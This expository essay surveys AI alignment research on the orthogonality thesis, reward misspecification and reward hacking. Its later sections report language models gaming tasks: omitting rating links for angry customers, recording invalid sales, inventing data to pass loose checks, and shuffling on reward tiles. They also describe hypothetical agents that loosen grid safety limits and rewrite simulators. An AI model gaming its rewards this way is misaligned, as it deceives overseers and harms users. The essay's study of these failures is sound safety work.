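Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, shows that this kind of argument requires three claims: there are moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels it to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". *Against Coercion* seems to assume the third claim when it uses the phrase "genuine moral agent", since we might not call a machine a moral agent if it knew the moral truth and ignored it.

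The view that moral judgement necessarily motivates is a form of moral internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

He nevertheless grants a strong form of internalism and argues that it wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis. Imagine a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. When she says that lying is wrong, a strong internalist must say that she isn't making a sincere moral judgement, only reporting what other people call wrong. This does not make her any less intelligent. In the same way, a machine could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips.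 Strong internalism implies only that its announcement was not a sincere moral judgement.

A critic could insist that such a machine lacks some moral knowledge and so is not fully intelligent. But it could still predict and plan, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence, and those abilities are enough to make it dangerous.

Even moral machines might not be good for us. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that we would also have to assume that the true moral claims are good for humans when AI systems apply them. Machines that followed Kant might refuse to lie to us or kill us, but not care whether we flourished. Häggström recalls a worse case from Bostrom's later work, in which only pleasure matters morally. A moral superintelligence would then have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human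 brains.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk is invalid. As they reconstruct it, one premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They accept each premise on its own but think the two use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which only serves a given goal.

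Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that plays Go. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could improve its chances by killing everybody. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to assume that the program could think so far beyond the board but never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that the program could have all of these thoughts but need not accept every one. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", the program will correctly reject the idea that keeping promises is better than breaking them when doing so makes no difference to its games.

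An intelligent agent can reflect on its final goal, but it needs a standard by which to compare that goal with others. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and 10 if it switches to protecting ecosystems. It still has the old goal while it is deciding, so it chooses the option that makes more paperclips and keeps that goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising machine could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer comes close to making it true by definition that final goals never change through reflection. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such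 a stable final goal is possible, and the Tall Order would undermine that assumption.

Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to outwit humanity could probably think about its own goals. But their argument also requires that the machine have a reason to change those goals, and that reason must either come from the goals it already has or motivate it independently of them. The second option reopens the dispute about moral realism. They consider that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but reply mainly that this would need further argument, when their own assumption that insight brings motivation needs further argument too.

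Häggström also notes that the conclusion is only about risk. Someone unsure about the Tall Order should lower their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. This is true, but estimating the size of the risk requires other evidence.

### When an agent gains by changing its goal

Miller and colleagues describe agents that do have a reason to change their final goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could make 10 more paperclips with Alice's help, and promises her a reward that would leave it with 3 fewer. Once she has helped, it would have more paperclips if it kept the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so it gets none of the extra paperclips.

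The machine could instead change its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 5. After Alice helps, paying her is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and cheating her is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the machine pays her. If Alice can foresee this, she will help, and the machine ends up with 7 more paperclips than before. It has adopted a new final goal because doing so served the old one.

Threats and bargaining can also give an agent a reason to change its utility function. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents were like this, they would get nothing. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably account for most such cases. The agent must expect the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe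 at least part of its utility function.

A smarter agent will usually understand these opportunities better, so its goals will come to depend on its intelligence. In a very competitive environment, where agents that fall slightly behind are destroyed, the survivors might give up almost everything they originally wanted and end up with nearly the same utility function. But an agent far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to change its goals, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies to it.

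These cases are good counterexamples to the every-environment reading, but they do not affect the possibility reading. They also do not suggest that intelligent agents become moral. The paperclip maximiser adopts honesty because doing so leads to more paperclips, and it would prefer to fool Alice into thinking it had changed. It might hide a mechanism that later restores its old goal.

Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, describes a middle position between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. An agent that revises its goal could settle on almost any goal under the orthogonality thesis, but only on the true morality under the Tall Order. It might instead be able to settle on a limited number of goals, some good for us and some bad. Designers would then have to choose a starting goal that leads to a good one.

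### Whether thinking already requires values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence and values cannot be separated in practice. They evolved together in animals, whose vision, for instance, picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. Any intelligent agent needs a similar filter, because it can't examine every possible course of action. With about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, a chess player would face some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen concludes that an agent devoted to a single goal such as making paperclips would be overwhelmed by possibilities.

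But chess programs don't examine every sequence of moves either, and they beat the best human players while pursuing a single goal. They estimate how promising each position is and concentrate on the best ones. These estimates serve the same purpose as the values of states in the Bellman equation, and a program trained to lose would learn different ones. Heylighen is right that an agent must evaluate its intermediate steps, but it could base those evaluations on any of a great many final goals.

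His argument works better against the claim that all goals are equally easy to combine with intelligence. A board-game program that has learned which positions lead to victory would be of little use to someone who wanted the pieces to end up in a pretty pattern. Much of what a system learns may be specific to the goal it was trained on, so a designer can't always make it intelligent first and then change its goal without losing some of its ability.

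### What training on human text changes

Heylighen also argues that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". He says there is zero probability that a model asked for a system that maximises paperclip production will propose human flesh as a raw material.

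A model that learns from human writing does not start from a random point in the space of possible goals, which is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the systems people build. But this does not reduce the probability of cruel goals to zero. Novels and crime reports contain many cruel plans, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue them. Later training can also make an improbable response common.

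Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a cruel response to some prompt. Developers then mistakenly train it with a reward of 1 for cruel responses and 0 for all others, minus β times the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the original odds of a cruel response by exp(1/β). If β is 0.1, the chance rises to about 2%. If β is 0.05, it rises to 99.8%. A large enough reward can make any response likely unless its original probability is exactly zero, and language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability. The model in the 2019 accident had also learned from human text before the flipped sign led it to write only what its raters had been told to mark down.

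Evidence on whether greater capability brings better goals is mixed. Heylighen cites findings that language models get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves. On Dung's distinction, this is progress in ability, and we would need separate evidence that the models' motives had improved. *Architectural Wisdom* points out that current models are far more capable than those of three years ago but still flatter their users and give unfaithful accounts of their own reasoning. A model's grasp of human values may still make it easier for designers to specify what they want, even if it does not determine what the model will pursue.

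## Why maximising a slightly wrong reward can go badly wrong

Designers who know what they want still have to express it as a reward function, and a small mistake in that function can cause a surprising amount of damage. In 1960, in a passage that Van Roy quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine we can't easily interfere with must be given "the purpose which we really desire".

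### How search amplifies error

A policy's return under the proxy reward is its true return plus an error, which may be positive or negative. An agent that maximises the proxy gains as much from raising the error as from raising the true return by the same amount. Where the true return is hard to raise, the agent will tend to end up with policies whose proxy return far exceeds their true return. An error that is the same for every policy does no harm, like a constant subtracted from every reward.

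Suppose a grader marks answers out of 10 and is almost always right. One answer in 10,000 is worthless but triggers a glitch that makes the grader award it 12. Someone who checked a hundred answers at random would probably never see the glitch. But if a system generates many answers and submits the one with the highest mark, it becomes more likely to submit a worthless answer as it generates more.

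| Answers generated | Chance of submitting a worthless answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of searching changes. Reinforcement learning searches differently, but once an answer that triggers the glitch gets a high reward, training makes such answers more likely.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls this effect "optimization amplification". It adds that strong training pushes a language model towards unusual outputs, which were rare in the reward model's training data. The reward model's scores are least reliable for these outputs, so errors may be most common among the outputs that training leads to.

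### Omissions, mismeasurements and means mistaken for ends

A reward function can leave out something that matters. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward omits the kitchen, it sometimes scores a better plan and a worse one equally, but it never scores the worse one higher. If it also omits the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

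Omissions do more damage when the agent can move resources from what the proxy omits to what it rewards. Suppose a robot divides 12 hours among cooking, cleaning and watering the garden, and the value of each is the natural logarithm of the hours it gets. Spending four hours on each gives a total value of 4.16. If the proxy omits the garden, moving time from the garden to cooking or cleaning always raises the proxy reward. When the garden gets only 36 seconds and the other two tasks split the rest equally, the true total is −1.02, and it falls without limit as the garden's time approaches zero. Skalse and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), which assumes diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs.

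Other reward functions include the right variable but measure it wrongly, like the camera that missed half the broken vases. Wang and colleagues give examples from language models. A reward model fitted to human choices may learn to reward an authoritative tone, because raters often chose answers with one. An AI judge's biases carry over into the reward. A program that checks only the final answer gives a fabricated argument the same score as a valid proof. An agent may also be able to interfere with the measurement itself, which is called reward tampering.

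A designer can also reward something that is useful only as a means. A simulated boat rewarded for hitting targets circled through the same ones without finishing its race, and a simulated cyclist rewarded for approaching its destination rode in circles instead of going there.

### The courier on the doorstep

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a small example to show how bad the results of a mistake of this last kind can be. The example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, with true rewards of 0, −1 and M. We can picture them as a courier robot's depot, a customer's doorstep and a completed delivery. The robot gets a reward of −1 for each step it spends on the doorstep because it is in the way there.

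The robot can move or stay, both at the depot and on the doorstep. Moving from the depot succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, because a parcel has to be ready. Moving from the doorstep always completes the delivery, and the robot then returns to the depot. The example ranks policies by their average reward per step, without discounting.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1/98, so that the robot waits 98 steps for a parcel on average. A round trip then takes 98 + 1 + 1 = 100 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, which is 0.99 per step. This is the best the robot can do. For other values, the best average is

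ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and gives the doorstep a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for a delivery. Under this proxy, a round trip earns 105 in 100 steps, or 1.05 per step, while standing on the doorstep earns 5 per step. So the robot that maximises the proxy carries one parcel to the doorstep and stays there forever. Its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible, whereas a robot that never left the depot would average 0.

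The smallest doorstep reward that causes this is M / (1 + the average wait). With M = 100, this threshold falls quickly as the average wait gets longer.

| Average wait for a parcel | Best true average | Doorstep reward above which the robot stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 33 | 50 |
| 8 steps | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| 98 steps | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 998 steps | 0.099 | 0.10 |

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that make the loss so large. First, deliveries are worth a lot, but the robot can't make them often. Second, the doorstep has a high value because a delivery is only one step away, and the robot can stay there as long as it likes even though the true reward there is far below average. A doorstep reward of 5 would do no harm if a parcel were always ready, or if the customer always took the parcel at once so that the robot could not linger.

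Marklund and colleagues describe the designer's mistake as confusing a state's reward with its value. The true rewards of the three states are 0, −1 and 100. Their values under the best policy, measured relative to the depot, are about 0, 97 and 99. A proxy that mixes 97.9% reward with 2.1% value is enough to keep the robot on the doorstep. They prove that any fixed proportion of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

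Learning the reward from human choices can introduce the same confusion. In one of their examples, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream. Similarly, a rater who sees one clip end at the depot and another end on the doorstep will prefer the second, because a delivery is coming. The standard method assumes that choices depend only on the rewards within each clip, so it assigns a high reward to the doorstep. If the clips last a single step, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. The courier then stays on the doorstep whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

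Researchers saw something similar in 2018 in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder that led towards a key, then stayed at the top. But the theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of the mixture is too restrictive for real settings. They have shown that a slight error can cause the worst possible outcome, but they haven't shown how often this happens.

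The bonuses that Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out would avoid the problem, since the courier would earn nothing extra by standing still.

### When no proxy is safe to maximise

The courier's designer might look for a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but can never mislead. Skalse and colleagues made this idea precise. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

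J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if no change of policy that raises the return under one lowers it under the other.

There are two easy ways for a pair to be unhackable. The reward functions may be equivalent, which means that they rank all the policies in the same order, or one of them may be trivial, which means that it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues proved that these are the only ways when the set contains all stationary policies, including those that randomise. (A stationary policy chooses according to the current state alone.)

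The cleaning robot's proxy that omitted only the kitchen was unhackable as long as the robot either cleaned a room or didn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A policy that cleans the attic with probability one half, and never cleans any other room, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

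The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it. We can picture policies as points on a map and each reward function as an even slope across it. If two slopes rise in different directions, some direction goes up one and down the other. Any set of policies that contains a small patch of the map, with room to move in every direction, therefore contains two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders. The only exceptions are when the slopes rise in the same direction or one of them is flat. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because they also contain such a patch.

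Finite sets of policies, such as those that never randomise, do allow other unhackable pairs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding that the policies must not all lie on a single line. If they do, two rewards must rank them in the same order or in opposite orders, unless one of the rewards values them all equally. The paper also shows that a mistaken model of the environment can cause the same reversals as a mistaken reward. Suppose the parcel robot has the correct penalty of 3 for breaking the vase but believes that the side door is always open. It then values the shortcut at 8 − 3 = 5 instead of 2.6, so it prefers the shortcut to the careful route, which is worth 4.05.

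Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only misranked policies have a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which training is unlikely to find. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. If the repaired proxy passes this weaker test, switching from the reference policy to the optimal one does not raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

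A hackable pair of reward functions also does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand and found that training on them led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety, but whether a particular agent goes wrong depends on the policies it passes through as it trains.

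### Goodhart's law as geometry

Training on a flawed proxy often helps at first and does harm later. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to control it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically.

A policy can be represented by its discounted visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the return rises as the visit counts move in that direction. Training on a proxy reward roughly follows the path that raises the proxy return fastest.

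As a simplified example, suppose a courier can make up to 4 deliveries an hour, with a noise level from 0 to 6. The owner's true reward is three times the number of deliveries minus the noise. The proxy relies on a sensor that counts noise as useful activity, so it adds the noise instead of subtracting it. The proxy rises fastest when the courier adds 1 unit of noise for every 3 extra deliveries.

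| Stage of training | Deliveries | Noise | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Deliveries reach their limit | 4 | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| End | 4 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

At first the robot can move freely. Moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, because the two reward directions are 37 degrees apart and any angle below 90 degrees is enough. Then deliveries reach their limit, which is one of the flat faces. The robot can now raise the proxy further only by making more noise, which slides it along that face and lowers the true reward from 10 to 6.

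Hitting a face can lower the true reward only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. In this example the angles are 37 and 18 degrees, so the true reward can fall. A more accurate proxy makes a fall less likely because it reduces the first angle. More training makes a fall more likely because the route meets more faces and turns further from the proxy's direction each time.

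Even a very small angle between the true and proxy rewards can be dangerous if the solid is flat. For the courier on the doorstep, the angle is only about 3 degrees. But no policy can spend more than 1% of its steps completing deliveries, so the solid is a very flat triangle, and tilting the reward slightly moves the best point from one corner to another.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is by generating small grids, trees and random environments, with random true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. We can't apply this rate to real systems, because their designers don't choose rewards at random. The rate also leaves out cases in which the true reward stopped rising at a poor level but never fell. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping optimisation before any fall, though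 it often loses some reward.

### Language models in the gridworlds

Experimenters can observe reward hacking directly if they track a true reward that the agent never receives. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, were built for this. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned them into text so that language models could play. Each game has an observed reward, the proxy, and some games also have a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted.

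The first tests used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B without further training. Each model played 100 episodes of each game, divided among five random seeds. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward penalises a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always penalises it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. In Tomato Watering, where an agent can use a bucket to make dry tomatoes look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden one.

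These gaps are weak evidence that the models were pursuing the observed reward, because the prompts did not mention rewards or explain the goal. A high hidden reward could also be accidental. One Qwen3 model did well in a game that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, but only because it walked onto the switch-off tile after mistaking it for something to collect.

In the second part of the study, Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to drive laps around a track, and it earns rewards for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models learned to step on and off a single arrow instead.

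| Model in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | −24.2 | −23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with no added training | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Training raised the hidden reward by about 23 points, but the observed reward by twice as much. The 14-billion-parameter model had the same outcome. Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, since the models settled on the nearest source of reward before discovering laps. Prompts that encouraged exploring, a longer memory of past moves and finer-grained credit for individual steps did not solve the problem. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove proper laps, earned only about 2 points more observed reward than the models that shuffled back and forth. Even a model that had discovered laps would have gained little extra reward by driving them, so the reward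 itself seems at least as much to blame as exploration.

### Specification gaming in reasoning models

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models on tasks closer to ordinary work. "Specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking, which the paper studies in models that have finished training. Three of the eight settings involve coding or a command line.

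In one setting, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. A model games the task if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a data-entry task, one of the instruction files is empty, and a model games the task by inventing an answer that passes a loose automatic check. Two programming settings include a test that expects a wrong output, so a program can pass every test only by giving that wrong output.

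Every leading model in the study gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Developers have since released much more capable models, so we can't infer from these results how often current models game such settings.

The comparison most relevant to reward maximisation used four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was the first with further training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning. In all four pairs, the second model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Much of the further training used mathematics and programming problems, so we would expect this pattern if the models had learned to exploit automatic checks.

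Other explanations are possible. Some of the earlier models could not complete the harder tasks, so they could not game them either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the training records of the leading models, so they can't tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that earned rewards in training and how much from the style of reasoning that such training produces.

### Whether patches are enough

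Most of the known cases did little harm. A boat going in circles loses a race in a video game, and its designers can see the problem and change the reward. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable with some care in practice. Someone might reasonably conclude that developers should fix each problem as it appears.

Fixes work against exploits that developers know about. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to record invalid sales, gaming in the sales setting fell almost to zero. Telling models that they could skip an impossible data-entry task brought the gaming rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The same kinds of instruction worked less well in the programming settings. The instructions named the exact exploit, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers of real products would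 not know every exploit in advance.

A patch removes a known failure, but the agent still searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose developers repair the faulty grader so that one answer in 100,000 triggers the glitch, instead of one in 10,000. A system that generates 10,000 answers now submits a worthless one 9.5% of the time, down from 63%. If it generates ten times as many answers, the rate returns to 63%.

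Marklund and colleagues describe how this could happen with a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute, then builds up to longer periods. A therapist with a reward learned from professional transcripts might earn reward for each short success and nothing after the patient recovers. It would then earn the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever, which would keep the patient from recovering. If the developer noticed and corrected this, the therapist might repeat the next intermediate step instead.

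Patching can be enough when an agent has few options, or when the remaining exploits are harder to find than an honest solution. But someone also has to notice the failure, which is easy when a boat goes in circles and harder when the flawed reward favours bad answers that look good. In the gridworlds, Çağatan and Zhao could detect every failure by checking the hidden reward. Developers of real systems rarely have such a reward to check, and if they did, they could train on it directly.

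## How much a designer would have to specify, and what limiting the optimisation gains

Designers can correct a flaw in a reward function once they know about it, but there may be too many possible flaws to rule out in advance. Marklund and colleagues formalise this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They argue that in realistic cases this minimum is far more than any designer could supply, but that conclusion depends on quantities nobody has measured.

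### What counts as a catastrophe

The theorem concerns a designer, an agent and an environment. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy, and an outcome can be a whole history of observations. The true reward and the proxy both depend only on the outcome, and the true reward lies between −1 and 1. The designer must choose the proxy without knowing how the environment works. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

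Marklund and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, people keep running the grid as before. If it acts at random, little changes, because even writing a change that the engineers would accept takes skill. They define "contemporary value" as the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward.

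Suppose a very capable agent maximises a reward function that has nothing to do with what anyone wants, such as an untrained neural network that assigns numbers to camera images. The agent would do everything it could to produce whichever images score highly, and might leave the world unrecognisable. The "primordial value" is the best expected true reward from maximising an uninformed reward function. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

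They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two values. The grid agent's performance could fall that low if its proxy penalised outages and rewarded passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could prevent them by loosening the safety limits, then rewrite the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid would then be at serious risk of a major blackout. An idle or random agent would not cause such a catastrophe, because it takes competence. But if we set the threshold at the contemporary value, even a result slightly worse than leaving the grid alone counts as catastrophic.

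### Measuring the information in a proxy

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the true reward is equally likely to be any of eight functions. A proxy that reveals which one it is carries 3 bits, because 2³ = 8, and a proxy that narrows the choice to two carries 2 bits. A proxy that the agent builds from a k-bit message can contain at most k bits about the true reward. A rater's choice between two given outcomes supplies at most 1 bit, so a proxy that needs 4 million bits needs at least 4 million such choices.

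The theorem gives the minimum for a proxy whose maximiser reaches the safety threshold v:

bits needed ≥ D(v ‖ b) / p

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. This is the probability that a capable agent could bring that outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure behind the KL penalty in language model training. Here it compares two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability v and one with probability b:

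D(v ‖ b) = v · log₂(v / b) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v) / (1 − b))

It is zero when the coins are identical, and grows as v rises above b.

### Why the bits multiply

To see how the proof works in a simple case, suppose that every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. One outcome in a thousand is safe, and one in a million is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which are attainable.

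We can picture this by sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups and drawing one group to be the outcomes the agent can attain. The agent then brings about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Because the designer must choose the proxy before the draw, a threshold of 0.5 requires the top-ranked outcome to be safe in at least half of the groups on average.

If the designer supplies no information about the rewards in a group, the top-ranked outcome there has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being safe. Raising that chance to one half takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.001), or about 4 bits, of information. Knowing the rewards in one group doesn't help predict those in another, so the designer has to supply this much for each of the million groups. Concentrating on some groups doesn't lower the total, because D is convex, so each further gain in a group's safety takes more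 bits than the last.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result to a contingency plan. The designer needs a long list of safe outcomes, because any single one will probably turn out to be unattainable. The general proof also covers rewards between the extremes. The half standard deviation in the baseline allows for negative rewards.

### How large the minimum is

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the divergence is

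0.5 · log₂(500) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.999) = 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits

If attainability is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. This is roughly the size of a plain-text novel, which is hardly prohibitive.

| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Divergence | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a thousand | 4 bits | 500 bytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a million | 4 bits | 0.5 megabytes |
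| 0.9 | 0.001 | one in a million | 8.5 bits | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.5 | one in a trillion | one in a million | 19 bits | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a trillion | 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes |

Making the baseline a billion times smaller multiplies the minimum by less than five, because the baseline enters through a logarithm, whereas making attainability a million times smaller multiplies the minimum by a million. Half a terabyte fits on an ordinary hard drive, but collecting that much information through choices between pairs of outcomes would take 4 trillion choices, or about 500 from every person alive. These figures are only minimums, so a designer who supplied half a megabyte might still end up with an unsafe proxy.

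Marklund and colleagues give a much larger estimate for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The total would then be millions or billions of terabytes.

The terabyte figure is the weaker part of this estimate. By the paper's own analysis, the divergence depends on how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to write the outcome out in full. If one log in 1,024 is safe, 10 bits are enough to identify a safe one, however long the logs are. With a threshold of 0.5, the divergence reaches a terabyte only if the baseline probability of a safe log is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. A log would then be safe only if trillions of separate details were all right.

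They may be very rare among all conceivable logs, since a random string of characters doesn't describe a working power grid. But most random strings don't describe anything that could happen, and the proxy only has to rank possible outcomes.

The estimate of attainability may be too generous. Suppose an outcome includes the results of forty coin tosses that the agent can't influence. No agent can then bring about a particular outcome with a probability above 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and real logs contain far more than forty random bits. The minimum is huge in this case only because the theorem counts every sequence of tosses as a separate outcome, so the designer has to state a preference about each one even though nobody cares how the coins land.

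### When one preference covers many outcomes

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one log is safe gives no information about another log that differs by one character. Real preferences are not independent in this way. For example, a wish to avoid blackouts applies to countless logs at once.

Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and different cells have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that attainability is now the probability that the agent can reach some outcome in a given cell. If logs that differ only in their coin tosses share a cell, the tosses no longer reduce attainability.

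They doubt that this solves the designer's problem. Suppose each policy leads to one certain outcome, and similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. The chance that a cell is attainable is then the same as the chance for any single outcome in it, so if that chance was one in a million for the outcome, it is also one in a million for the cell.

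This extreme case is the most favourable one for their conclusion. If instead a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, then at least one is attainable 63% of the time, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 6. Real cells probably lie somewhere between these cases, and the minimum depends heavily on where.

Both versions also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. But people have arranged their surroundings to make good outcomes easier to reach, for example by putting vases on shelves and circuit breakers in power grids. An agent that studied its environment could therefore learn something about what its designer wanted.

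The theorems show that if there are enough unrelated outcomes, each hard to attain, no proxy of manageable size is safe for a very capable agent to maximise. It is still an open question whether human preferences over real outcomes have that structure.

### What language models already know

A pretrained language model already contains a lot of information about what people want and fear, so a designer doesn't have to supply all the information in a proxy from scratch.

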